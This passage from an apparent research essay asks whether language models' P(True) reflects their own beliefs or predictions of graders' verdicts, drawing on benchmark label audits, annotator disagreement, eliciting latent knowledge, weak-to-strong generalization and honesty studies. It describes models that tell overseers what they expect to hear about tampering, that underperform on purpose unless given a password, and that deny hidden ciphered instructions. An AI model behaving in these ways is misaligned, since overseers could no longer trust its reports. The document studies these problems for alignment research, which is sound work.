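In formal logic and professional law, models matched the answer key on faulty questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues think the models may have memorised the questions. If so, those models could predict the key's mistakes, and their prediction of the key would differ from their credence even for errors that began as random slips. Mistakes are easier to memorise when they are copied from one benchmark to another. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, note that developers rarely revise labels after release and that later benchmarks often reuse them, errors included. Of the items their statistical method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

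Many faults in answer keys are less clear-cut than a wrong answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of a medical answer key by Claude Opus 5.5, with a second reviewer instructed to defend the key. Among 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 objections survived the review. The key's answer was plainly wrong for 4 of these questions and outdated for 2. Another 15 questions had an equally defensible alternative answer, and 39 were ambiguous or flawed. Clinicians have yet to check these judgements.

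Correcting a benchmark can improve a model's apparent calibration. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) revised 1,143 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On the text-only items whose question or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100. This subset exaggerates the effect because every item in it had a fault. On the full set, the error fell from 45 to 36, so wrong labels explained part of the apparent overconfidence, but most of it remained.

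*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller audit that included P(True), which the models reported as a number. Meyer and colleagues put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and checked every answer that string matching had rejected. "Hazell" had been rejected because the answer key had "James Hazell", and the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors instead of eight. After corrections, and excluding one disputed question about the origin of French fries, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%. Meyer and colleagues remark that a confident correct answer with a wrong label looks exactly like overconfidence.

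Their audit could only raise accuracy, because they did not review answers that had matched the key. It widened the gap between accuracy and DeepSeek's average P(True) of 0.78, from about 8 points to 13. If P(True) were a forecast of the key's verdict, we would expect its average to be closer to the uncorrected pass rate, as it is here. But this is very weak evidence, because only nine errors remained and the average was well below both rates.

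### What a labelling convention changes

Some apparent label errors come from a labelling convention, a rule or habit for marking loose, vague or incomplete statements. If the convention changes what the statement means, the model and the grader should both judge the new claim, and c changes. If it changes only the mark, c stays the same and s or f changes.

Rounding can change what a sentence claims or only how it is marked. The sentence "Light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second" is slightly off, since the figure is 299,792. In conversation, a round number normally means "about that much", so the sentence is true. In an exam that asks for six figures, the same sentence is false. But if a marking program rejects "300,000" simply because the stored string is "299,792", the mark changes without any change in the claim. To avoid this, Zhai and colleagues compared answers using a fixed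 numerical tolerance.

"Some goldfish have gills" is true, since all of them do, but a labeller may mark it false because it suggests that some don't. Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature. It is usually not considered part of what the sentence says, because the speaker can take it back without contradiction by adding "and in fact all of them do". On this view, the labeller's convention affects the mark but not whether the sentence is true. With c at 0.99, s at 0.60 and f at 0.05, the predicted verdict is 0.59. An answer key can also make the opposite mistake and count a false statement as true. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) lists questions that ask about "all" cases although the keyed answer fits only some of them. A grader who follows such a key has a high f.

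Even with a goldfish's length to the millimetre, a model may have no firm answer to whether "This goldfish is large" is true, because "large" is vague. If the prompt defines "large" as longer than 12 centimetres, the statement has a precise meaning. If only the labellers have that definition, it changes their marks but not what the model was asked. If there is no definition, people's use of "large" is evidence of what the word means, so a model that reports a credence and a model that forecasts ordinary speakers' verdicts would rely on much the same information. A P(True) near 0.5 would then fit both readings, and on neither would it imply doubt about the fish's length.

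For fiction, the convention usually changes what a sentence claims. Sherlock Holmes never existed, so "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is false as a claim about London's past residents. In a literature quiz, people read it as a claim about the stories, and that claim is true. A high P(True) in the quiz is therefore no evidence that the model is predicting a verdict. A P(True) of 0.59 for the sentence about gills would be evidence of that, because a model with accurate information about fish should have high credence in that sentence.

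The standard example of a false presupposition is "The present king of France is bald". Bertrand Russell thought it was false, while P. F. Strawson thought it was neither true nor false, because there is no such king. A True/False form has no option for Strawson's answer, so a convention might require labellers to mark the sentence false. That label is correct if Russell was right, but if Strawson was right, it only reflects the convention. The labellers would presumably also mark "The present king of France has a full head of hair" false. An accurate forecaster of their labels would give both sentences a P(True) near zero, even though they look like opposites.

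For partly right answers, it is unclear what "true" applies to. If a key gives "China" as the place where people first bred goldfish, the answer "Asia" is true, but a grader may find it too imprecise. FactForm scores such answers from a fixed table. If neither the references nor the retrieved evidence settles the matter, a less specific answer gets a base score of 0.85 and an answer with only some of the requested items gets 0.6. A false statement about what was asked cuts the score to a quarter. These scores are marking conventions rather than credences, since anyone who knows the answer is China is more than 85% sure that China is in Asia.

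### Labellers who go on disagreeing

Labellers given the same instructions don't all follow the same convention. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which people read one sentence and judge whether a second follows from it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

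If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single peak around the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks to some of the ratings, then tested both on ten ratings they had held back. For most pairs, the two predicted the held-back ratings equally well. Where they differed, the mixture nearly always did better, which suggests that the raters had split into groups with different answers. Disagreements often persisted when the researchers collected more ratings or changed how much context the raters saw. In one example, the split seemed to come from an implicature.

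*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) gives examples in which the second sentence adds a detail missing from the first. Of 100 annotators, 97 accepted the addition of "said the report", 32 accepted "American" and 7 accepted "all year round". By a strict standard none of these details follows, so f was 0.97, 0.32 and 0.07 respectively. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) attributes such splits partly to the annotators, some of whom accept a plausible addition as implied while others require strict entailment. Ambiguity in the text itself can also cause disagreement. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which uses a task on how parts of a text relate to each other, attributes 31% of 300 annotations to such ambiguity.

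Some researchers now want a model's probabilities to match the distribution of human judgments. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced the ChaosNLI dataset in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* They treat disagreement as a property of the population and measure how far a model's output probabilities are from the distribution of human labels. By this standard, if 60 of 100 people accept a statement, the ideal P(True) is 0.60, even if the model knows every relevant fact.

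### Whether confidence falls where labellers split

If P(True) forecasts labellers, it should be less extreme where they disagree. Two studies from 2026 tested related measures.

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had small models decide whether a student's explanation met a marking criterion in high-school mathematics, then state the probability that their decision was correct. Three experts judged each of the same 2,100 cases and were unanimous in 90% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5's average stated probability was 0.909 where the experts agreed and 0.833 where they split. The averages were 0.824 and 0.769 for GPT-5.4 nano, and 0.994 and 0.980 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Haiku was also less confident about cases that took the experts longer.

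The second study, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), used option-letter probabilities, which are closer to P(True). Five people judged each of 225 inference items twice, once with a written premise and once with an image in its place. The study compared their judgements with the outputs of 13 open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with human uncertainty (median 0.235 for text and 0.147 for images). Five judgements per item give only a rough measure of human uncertainty, which would lower these correlations.

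The labellers in that study were often confident even when they disagreed. On a six-point scale, their average confidence for the written items was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. So a split among labellers doesn't necessarily mean any of them is in doubt.

Neither result shows which reading is correct. A student's unclear explanation is a good reason for both an expert and a model with its own credences to be unsure, and Burleigh warns that such correlations don't reveal the mechanism. The weak correlations are some evidence that these small models don't forecast human labels accurately, but they may still be forecasting them badly. A better test would use statements like the one about gills, where the fact is clear but labellers disagree. A credence should stay near 1 for these statements, while a forecast should be close to the share of labellers who mark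 them true.

### Users who want the verdict

For some purposes, people want the predicted verdict. Social scientists use language models in place of human coders to sort large numbers of texts into categories such as "hate speech" or "opinion". Wang and Li (2026) state in *Beyond Hard Labels* that in their setting "human labels define the target". A model with its own theory of hate speech would be less useful to these researchers than one that predicts how the coders would apply the codebook.

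Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to give a probability for each category, such as "factual", "writer opinion" or "mixed". They compared the answers with human votes on 3,575 news sentences, each judged by five people. When a model chose "factual" or "writer opinion", a higher probability generally went with a larger share of the human votes. They found no comparable trend for "mixed". The full probabilities were also closer to the distribution of human votes than the single most likely category was. Wang and Li then combined the models' output with a small sample of human labels to estimate quantities such as the difference in opinion between left-wing and centrist outlets. Using the probabilities instead of single categories reduced the error of these estimates by 3% to 21%.

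Someone who asks how long goldfish remember wants the fact, so when f is large, a single P(True) can't serve both that person and someone who wants to predict the grader's verdict. A credence is more flexible. If f is wrong by 0.05, a predicted verdict on the goldfish myth calculated from the credence is off by less than 0.05, but a credence calculated from the predicted verdict can be off by 0.12 or more.

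## Two policies that fit the same training labels

A policy is a rule that turns an input into an answer. Even when every training label is correct, more than one policy can fit them all. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem using two policies, one that answers questions honestly, as well as the model can, and one that predicts what a human would answer.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that came out of work with Christiano, describes the two policies as short programs that differ only in their last line. Both build a picture of the world from the input and deduce further statements from it. The honest program finds the deduced statement that the question is about and puts it into words. The mimicking program looks for a deduced statement of the form "the human answers A to question Q" and outputs A. It doesn't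 have to interpret the question, which it treats as a string of characters shown to a human.

Suppose both programs receive a lever log showing that a goldfish found its food at the right hour after a month away. Both deduce that the fish remembered, and that a labeller who believes the myth that goldfish forget after three seconds, and hasn't seen the log, would say it didn't. Asked whether the fish remembered, the honest program answers "yes" and the mimicking program answers "no". Both have the same information about the fish, so evidence that a model knows about goldfish memory doesn't show which policy it follows.

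### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through the problem using an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor that uses the camera images so far and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted images people rate highly. The plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the images. A plan that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture gets the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe.

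The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge.

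Christiano and colleagues consider what the reporter might learn if the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The direct translator converts the probabilities that the predictor has already computed into the human's variables. For instance, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds the points the diamond occupies and reports which description fits. The human simulator takes only the images and actions from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

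| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases include safe diamonds and obvious thefts, and the reporters agree on both. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that the images are identical when the diamond is safe and when a thief has hacked the camera, so the human simulator must give the same answers in both situations.

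Suppose a guard who sees the diamond on the screen allows a 1% chance of invisible tampering, while the predictor has computed a 98% chance that the diamond is gone. For the statement "The diamond is on its pedestal", the human simulator's P(True) is 0.99 and the direct translator's is 0.02. Looking harder wouldn't help the guard, because the images show no sign of tampering.

Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a clear failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. They write that a model is most likely to know this when it correctly predicts the observable results of an event but claims the event didn't occur. This is similar to checking P(True) against a bet or a plan, but it uses the model's own forecasts instead of a bet.

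### Why training might favour the human simulator

People produced the labels by looking at videos, so simulating those people is, in a sense, the correct way to reproduce the labels. Whenever a person makes a predictable mistake, the human simulator copies it, while the direct translator incurs a higher loss for disagreeing with the label. This is the earlier log-loss result applied to a choice between two rules.

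Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They describe the model's environment as a diagram of causes and effects and call a variable latent for someone who can't observe it directly. In one of their examples, a model answers questions about weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. The developers have the same reports, so they can't check answers about sunshine directly. An evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An honest answer is the one the model considers most probable. An agent is "robustly capable" if it chooses the best policy for its reward under every possible change in conditions.

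There is a proof that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it answers with whatever the evaluator believes. Much of this follows from the definitions, since an agent that gets the highest possible reward must match the evaluator's guesses wherever it can predict them, including the wrong ones. Real models don't reach the highest possible reward, so the theorem describes where unlimited training would lead. Experiments are needed to find out how far an actual model has gone in that direction.

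Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about dealing with faulty labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative, so that harmless differences in wording don't count against the direct translator. They could train a second model to point out how a human judgement might be wrong, and leave a case unlabelled if this makes the person unsure. They could also look for the few examples that favour simulation and discard or relabel them. These methods help most when someone can recognise the mistake once it has been pointed out, so a misconception that every available labeller would defend is harder to remove.

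The human simulator may also be easier to learn because the model already contains most of it. A system that predicts what people write or do needs a model of people, and a reporter that shares its parameters could reuse that model. But the honest program needs a way to translate the system's internal statements into ordinary language. If, for example, this translation takes 10,000 bits to describe and looking up what the human would say takes 1,000, a learner that prefers shorter descriptions starts out favouring the human simulator by 9,000 bits.

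The honest program might be able to recover those bits from the model of humans, which should include a great deal about what people's words mean. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* calls this very plausible, and it would remove the gap. But the post describes two cases where it might not work. If the model represents people as networks of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract word meanings from it. If it represents people's reasoning at a higher level, including their mistakes, the simplest way to extract the meanings may be to copy the mistakes too.

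Christiano proposed deliberately recovering the extra bits needed to specify the honest translation. The learner would first specify the world, with a gap where the human should be, and both ways of answering. It would then fill in the human under the condition that the two ways agree. Very few possible humans use language correctly, so this condition would supply much of the human's description, and the bits saved could offset the extra ones. The follow-up post lists many ways this can go wrong. One version requires agreement only on questions the human ought to understand, and a learner can satisfy it by filling the gap with a human who understands nothing. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal to that version.

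Even perfect labels don't guarantee honesty. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. If all the labels are right, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's labels are both optimal policies during training. The two policies give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The second theorem generalises this. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favour some robustly capable agents over others, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

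The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. It may be avoidable, because real training methods favor some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias, and the remaining arguments are mostly about which rules it favors.

### Why training might favour the direct translator

The human simulator has to contain the human's whole picture of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it, while the direct translator only needs to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. This suggests that the honest policy is simpler, particularly if developers train a separate reporter for a narrow type of question, such as where diamonds are.

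The objection is that the translator gets longer as the predictor grows, while a program that simulates a human stays the same length. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three rules. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell, while the humans see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid and think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells behind each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator needs only the humans' rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is the shorter program when the objects are large enough.

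Another reason to expect translation is that simulation takes more computation. To answer even one question, the simulator must work out what a human would conclude from the images, whereas the translator can use results the predictor has already computed. A penalty on computation might therefore favour honesty. But if the human's reasoning is easy in all of the training cases, the simulator again needs only a fixed amount of computation, and with a big enough predictor the translator needs more. Harder cases help only if the translator can solve them and the simulator can't, and some, such as decoding an encrypted message, may be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues still find this approach more promising than their earlier ideas, since they can't rule out a dataset that gives the translator a lasting advantage.

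Penalising reporters that depend on late results in the predictor's computation might also help. The predictor works out that a thief takes the diamond before it works out every later image, so a direct translator could answer early, while a simulator would have to wait for the full video. Christiano and colleagues reply with a counterexample in which a thief first hacks the camera so thoroughly that nobody will ever notice, and will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. After the hack, the theft is still undecided, but it is already certain that the guard will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter penalised for depending on late results can therefore answer sooner by relying on what the guard will believe.

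After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals. One proposal imagines a series of thefts in which the thief puts a screen with a false picture in front of the camera, more quickly each time, until the screen goes up between two frames. A direct translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next. A human simulator's answer is "theft" until the screen goes up too fast to see, then suddenly switches to "all is well". Penalising such jumps would favour the translator if small changes in the predictor's internal state always meant small changes in the world, but they may not. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting a "not" changes its state only slightly but could mean that the diamond is gone instead of safe.

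Although there are many of these counterexamples, they show only that an existing language model's P(True) isn't guaranteed to be honest. They don't show that simulation is common. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as anyone can describe a consistent case where it fails, however unlikely the case is. They chose this standard because they want strategies that keep working for systems much more capable than today's.

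If the honest rule is simpler, that advantage also has to outweigh the extra loss it incurs on mislabelled statements. Suppose, as an idealisation, that training selects the rule with the lowest total of description length and loss, both in bits, and that the honest rule is 10,000 bits shorter. In the earlier goldfish example, a model that gave the myth a low probability had an average loss per label 1.50 nats (about 2.2 bits) higher than one that matched the annotators. At that rate, the extra loss cancels the honest rule's advantage after roughly 4,600 labels on such myths, or about 4.6 million labels in total if one in a thousand concerns such a myth. With fewer labels or rarer myths, training still selects the honest rule.

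Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about the margin of error. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, they write, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, but if training takes a billion error-free examples, the rate must be about one in a billion. So learning from fewer examples makes errors less dangerous, provided that it doesn't also favour the simulator.

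### When the model's concepts are not the human's

So far the direct translator has had something definite to translate, because a diamond's coordinates determine whether it is in the vault in a way anyone would agree on. Christiano and colleagues worry more about an ontology mismatch, where the model divides up the world differently from people. In one of their simplest examples, which come from physics, a human thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI system represents the world as atoms. They also imagine a system that makes good long-term forecasts using principles about how ideas spread that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or desires. They are most concerned about a mismatch too messy to describe as a difference in level of detail.

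A mismatch between the model's concepts and a human's helps the human simulator, because it doesn't have to translate between them. It needs only the predicted images, which people and the model share, and a model of how people interpret images. The further apart the concepts are, the more complicated the direct translator becomes, while the simulator's task stays the same.

The same difficulty can arise with goldfish. Suppose a model represents a fish's memory as many separate associations, each fading at its own rate and returning with practice. No single variable in the model then corresponds to "Goldfish remember things for months." An honest P(True) would need a rule for how many associations must survive, and how strongly, before the sentence counts as true. The obvious source for that rule is how people use the word "remember". As with "large", the model would have to rely on human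 usage for the sentence's meaning, but it could still use its own information about how quickly the associations fade. A simulator would take both the meaning and the conclusion from people.

Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorems by assuming that the model and the real environment have the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They also ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model of the world. For such a variable, the distinction between a credence and a forecast of a verdict partly breaks down, because the model has no proposition in its own terms to hold a credence about.

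This problem may be less severe for language models than for the vault's predictor, because language models learned from text in which people use human concepts. Christiano and colleagues grant that such models may think mostly in human concepts, but they also consider it possible that some of the computation is quite alien and will become harder to understand as models improve. It would then be increasingly unclear whether a model is explaining its own beliefs or predicting what a person would say.

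### Strong students with weak supervisors

The arguments from simplicity and computation can't settle what gradient descent does in practice. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, approached the question experimentally at OpenAI by letting a small language model stand in for the fallible human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Their main measure was

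share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a performance score. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover nothing.

All of the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the computation used to pretrain them ranged over seven orders of magnitude. There were three kinds of task:

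| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, including ethics, common sense and inference | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A loss term that rewards confidence in the student's own predictions |
| Chess puzzles: find the best move | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
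| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra pretraining-style fine-tuning on the task's text, without labels |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting. The extra loss term had its largest effect with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, where it raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term strengthens the student's own predictions even when they contradict the labels, so it works only if those predictions improve on the labels.

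Burns and colleagues also measured how far students copied mistakes. After ordinary fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high, and often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A student that always gave the true answer would agree with it on 70, but one that agrees on 80 must share at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. Some shared mistakes may not be copied, since a question that is hard for one model may be hard for another. But the course of training also suggests copying. When students were much larger than their supervisors, the students' accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment, which requires knowing the true answers, would have raised the median share recovered on the language tasks by 15 percentage points.

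Larger students, however, copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence term reduced copying further, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, the students ended up closer to the truth than to their training labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models when data is limited. In preliminary experiments with different kinds of error, students were more accurate when the errors were harder to imitate.

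This favours the honest policy over exact imitation, at least for short training on a small model's labels. It is weaker evidence against the verdict reading, because a student can beat its supervisor while forecasting the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time. The student can tell true statements from false ones but can't predict which ones the supervisor will get wrong. Its best forecast of the label "True" is then 0.7 for every true statement and 0.3 for every false one. If the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "True", the student scores 100%, even though its P(True) is still a forecast of the supervisor's verdict. The same cutoff would give the wrong answer for the goldfish myth, where the forecast was 0.62 although the statement was false.

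The size of the probabilities would distinguish these cases better than accuracy would. On statements it knows well, a student reporting credences should give probabilities close to 0 or 1, whereas one forecasting the supervisor's labels should stay away from 0 and 1 by about the supervisor's error rate. The confidence term makes this comparison harder because it pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 in both cases.

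A student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and end up right 75% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tries to explain this by complementary knowledge, meaning that the student already knows things the supervisor doesn't and adds what the labels teach it. If so, the gain comes from the student's own information.

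That information may itself be human opinion. Burns and colleagues warn of "pretraining leakage", meaning that their student models had read a great deal of text by people who perform these tasks well, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. They also warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour very clearly, while their students may not have had an existing representation of a small model's errors. Both differences make honesty look easier in the experiment than it may be with human graders. In the chatbot task, the correct label was itself a human preference, so even the ceiling model was predicting human verdicts.

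### Fine-tuning for honesty in general

Developers can also train a model to be honest on one kind of material and test it on another. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, did this at Anthropic with five settings in which a Claude model often makes statements that it appears to know are false. Their methods could not use labels from these settings, because honesty matters most where nobody can check the answers. The best fine-tuning method, which trained the models to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception, raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding prompts that ask for honesty raised it to 65%.

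In one setting, Wang and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when they were phrased neutrally but wrongly when the user seemed to want the answer for a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbour's WiFi password. The honesty rate therefore began at 0%. They argue that more truthful answers after fine-tuning can't come from newly learned facts, because the fine-tuning data contained none of the answers.

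This supports the idea that a model can contain an answer it doesn't give, and that general training can get the model to give it. It doesn't show whether that answer is the model's own belief or its prediction of a grader's verdict. The usual evidence that the model knew better was that it answered correctly without the pressure, and a model that predicts a well-informed grader's verdicts would do that too.

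In another setting, which resembles the weak-to-strong experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to imitate a weaker model's answers to mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. They then showed the model its own solutions, still without the password, and asked it whether the solutions contained false statements. It rated a randomly chosen false solution as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one about 87% of the time, so the training had not erased the information that the answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues call this evidence significant but not definitive, since the model may sometimes believe its wrong answers. When they had the model write the user's next message, it acknowledged an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones.

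A third setting is closer to the vault. The model learned to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny receiving any. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell whether the denial is true, so the model couldn't find the hidden instruction by simulating that overseer and would have to use its own information. The averages combine this setting with the other four, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from it. The honesty training is also ambiguous in the same way as the vault. If people can recognise every honest answer in the training examples, "say what you believe" and "say what a reviewer would call honest" fit those examples equally well.

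## Asking about the fact and asking what others would say

A more direct test than honesty training is to compare the model's own answer with its forecasts of other people's answers. A researcher puts one statement to the model in three separate conversations: "Is it true?", "Would most people say it is true?" and "Would a fact-checker mark it true?" On the credence reading, the answer to the first question should follow the evidence, however popular the statement is. On the verdict reading, it should match one of the two forecasts, even when most people or the fact-checker would be wrong.

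How much the test can show depends on the statements. Suppose a model's real estimates are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Statement | Credence | Chance that a random adult calls it true | Chance that a fact-checker marks it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish live in water | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Goldfish remember for only three seconds | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| A certain goldfish remembered its feeding hour for a month, according to a log that only the model has seen | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

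The statement about water is useless for the test because every question about it gets the same answer. The three-second myth separates a credence from a forecast of popular opinion, but 0.05 and 0.07 are too close to separate a credence from a forecast of a fact-checker's verdict. The test can separate those two only when the model has better evidence than the fact-checker, as it does about the fish in the log.

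It is also safer to ask what one randomly chosen person would say than what "most people" would say. If a model assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that 60% of adults believe the myth, it should also assign a probability near 1 to most people calling the myth true, but only 0.60 to a randomly chosen adult doing so. A P(True) of 0.60 could therefore be a perfect forecast of individual verdicts and still differ greatly from the model's answer about "most people".

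### A precedent with human crowds

People can have their own answer to a question and also a prediction of what others will say, and the difference between the two can be useful. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they expected others to answer. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

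The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets more votes than people forecast. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, give a worked example in which 80% of people vote yes and forecast a yes share of 95%, while the other 20% vote no and forecast 80%. The average forecast is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92%

"Yes" gets 80% of the votes, which is less than people expected. "No" gets 20% when people expected 8%, so the method picks "no", which is correct.

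Prelec and colleagues also show that confidence can't replace forecasts of other people's votes. They construct two imaginary questions. In both, two thirds of people vote yes, yes-voters are 67% confident and no-voters are 83% confident. But the right answer is "no" for one question and "yes" for the other, and only the forecasts differ. Where "no" is right, yes-voters expect 86% of people to vote yes and no-voters expect 71%, both more than the actual 67%. Where "yes" is right, they expect 50% and 25%, both less than the actual share. Since a collection of P(True) values contains only something like votes and confidences, a researcher who wants to know what a model expects others to think has to ask the model that separately.

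Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. The method works when some people know the answer and also know that most others don't. Someone who votes no on Philadelphia has a credence that clearly differs from her forecast, because she thinks the claim is false but expects most people to call it true.

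### Models that answer both questions

No published study appears to have tested all three wordings on a language model. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) lists several ways to present a statement, including "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?", but these all ask for the model's own answer.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) come closest to running this test in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most other people would. They read the answers from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", much as researchers measure P(True). An average of 23 people per statement also answered both questions.

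A model's two answers differed about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree, and 57% did. GPT-3.5 put the probability that it would agree that experience is imperative to run a country at 0.95, but the probability that others would agree at only 0.40. Among the human participants, 86% agreed and 95% thought that most others would. So the models could distinguish the two questions, but the difference between their answers was not always in the right direction.

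Many of the statements were like "A grain of sand is very small", where people are right and know that others agree. A model would give matching answers there whether it reported its own credences or predicted popular opinion, so the 90% agreement is weak evidence that the models answer every question by predicting popular opinion. The aphorisms are no better as a test, since whether success is mostly showing up is hardly a matter of fact. The study would bear more directly on P(True) if it had used several hundred common misconceptions.

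Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models to predict how other models, rather than people, would answer. They tested five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, on questions about common sense, short factual passages, advanced academic subjects and future events. Each model answered each question 25 times and also estimated what percentage of language models would answer "yes". The surprisingly popular method gave no consistent gain in accuracy. On 35 academic questions, the opposite of its choice was right 80% of the time, although they claim large gains on academic questions in an appendix. On the future events, every way of combining the answers performed at chance.

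The models forecast the vote accurately, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. The researchers conclude that models predict other models' answers better than they identify what is true. The accurate forecasts have a simpler explanation than the verdict reading, which is that the models often make the same mistakes. When several of them got a question from a mathematics benchmark wrong, they converged on the same wrong answer 53% of the time. A model that predicts others will answer as it does will therefore usually forecast well, even if it has no separate representation of their opinions.

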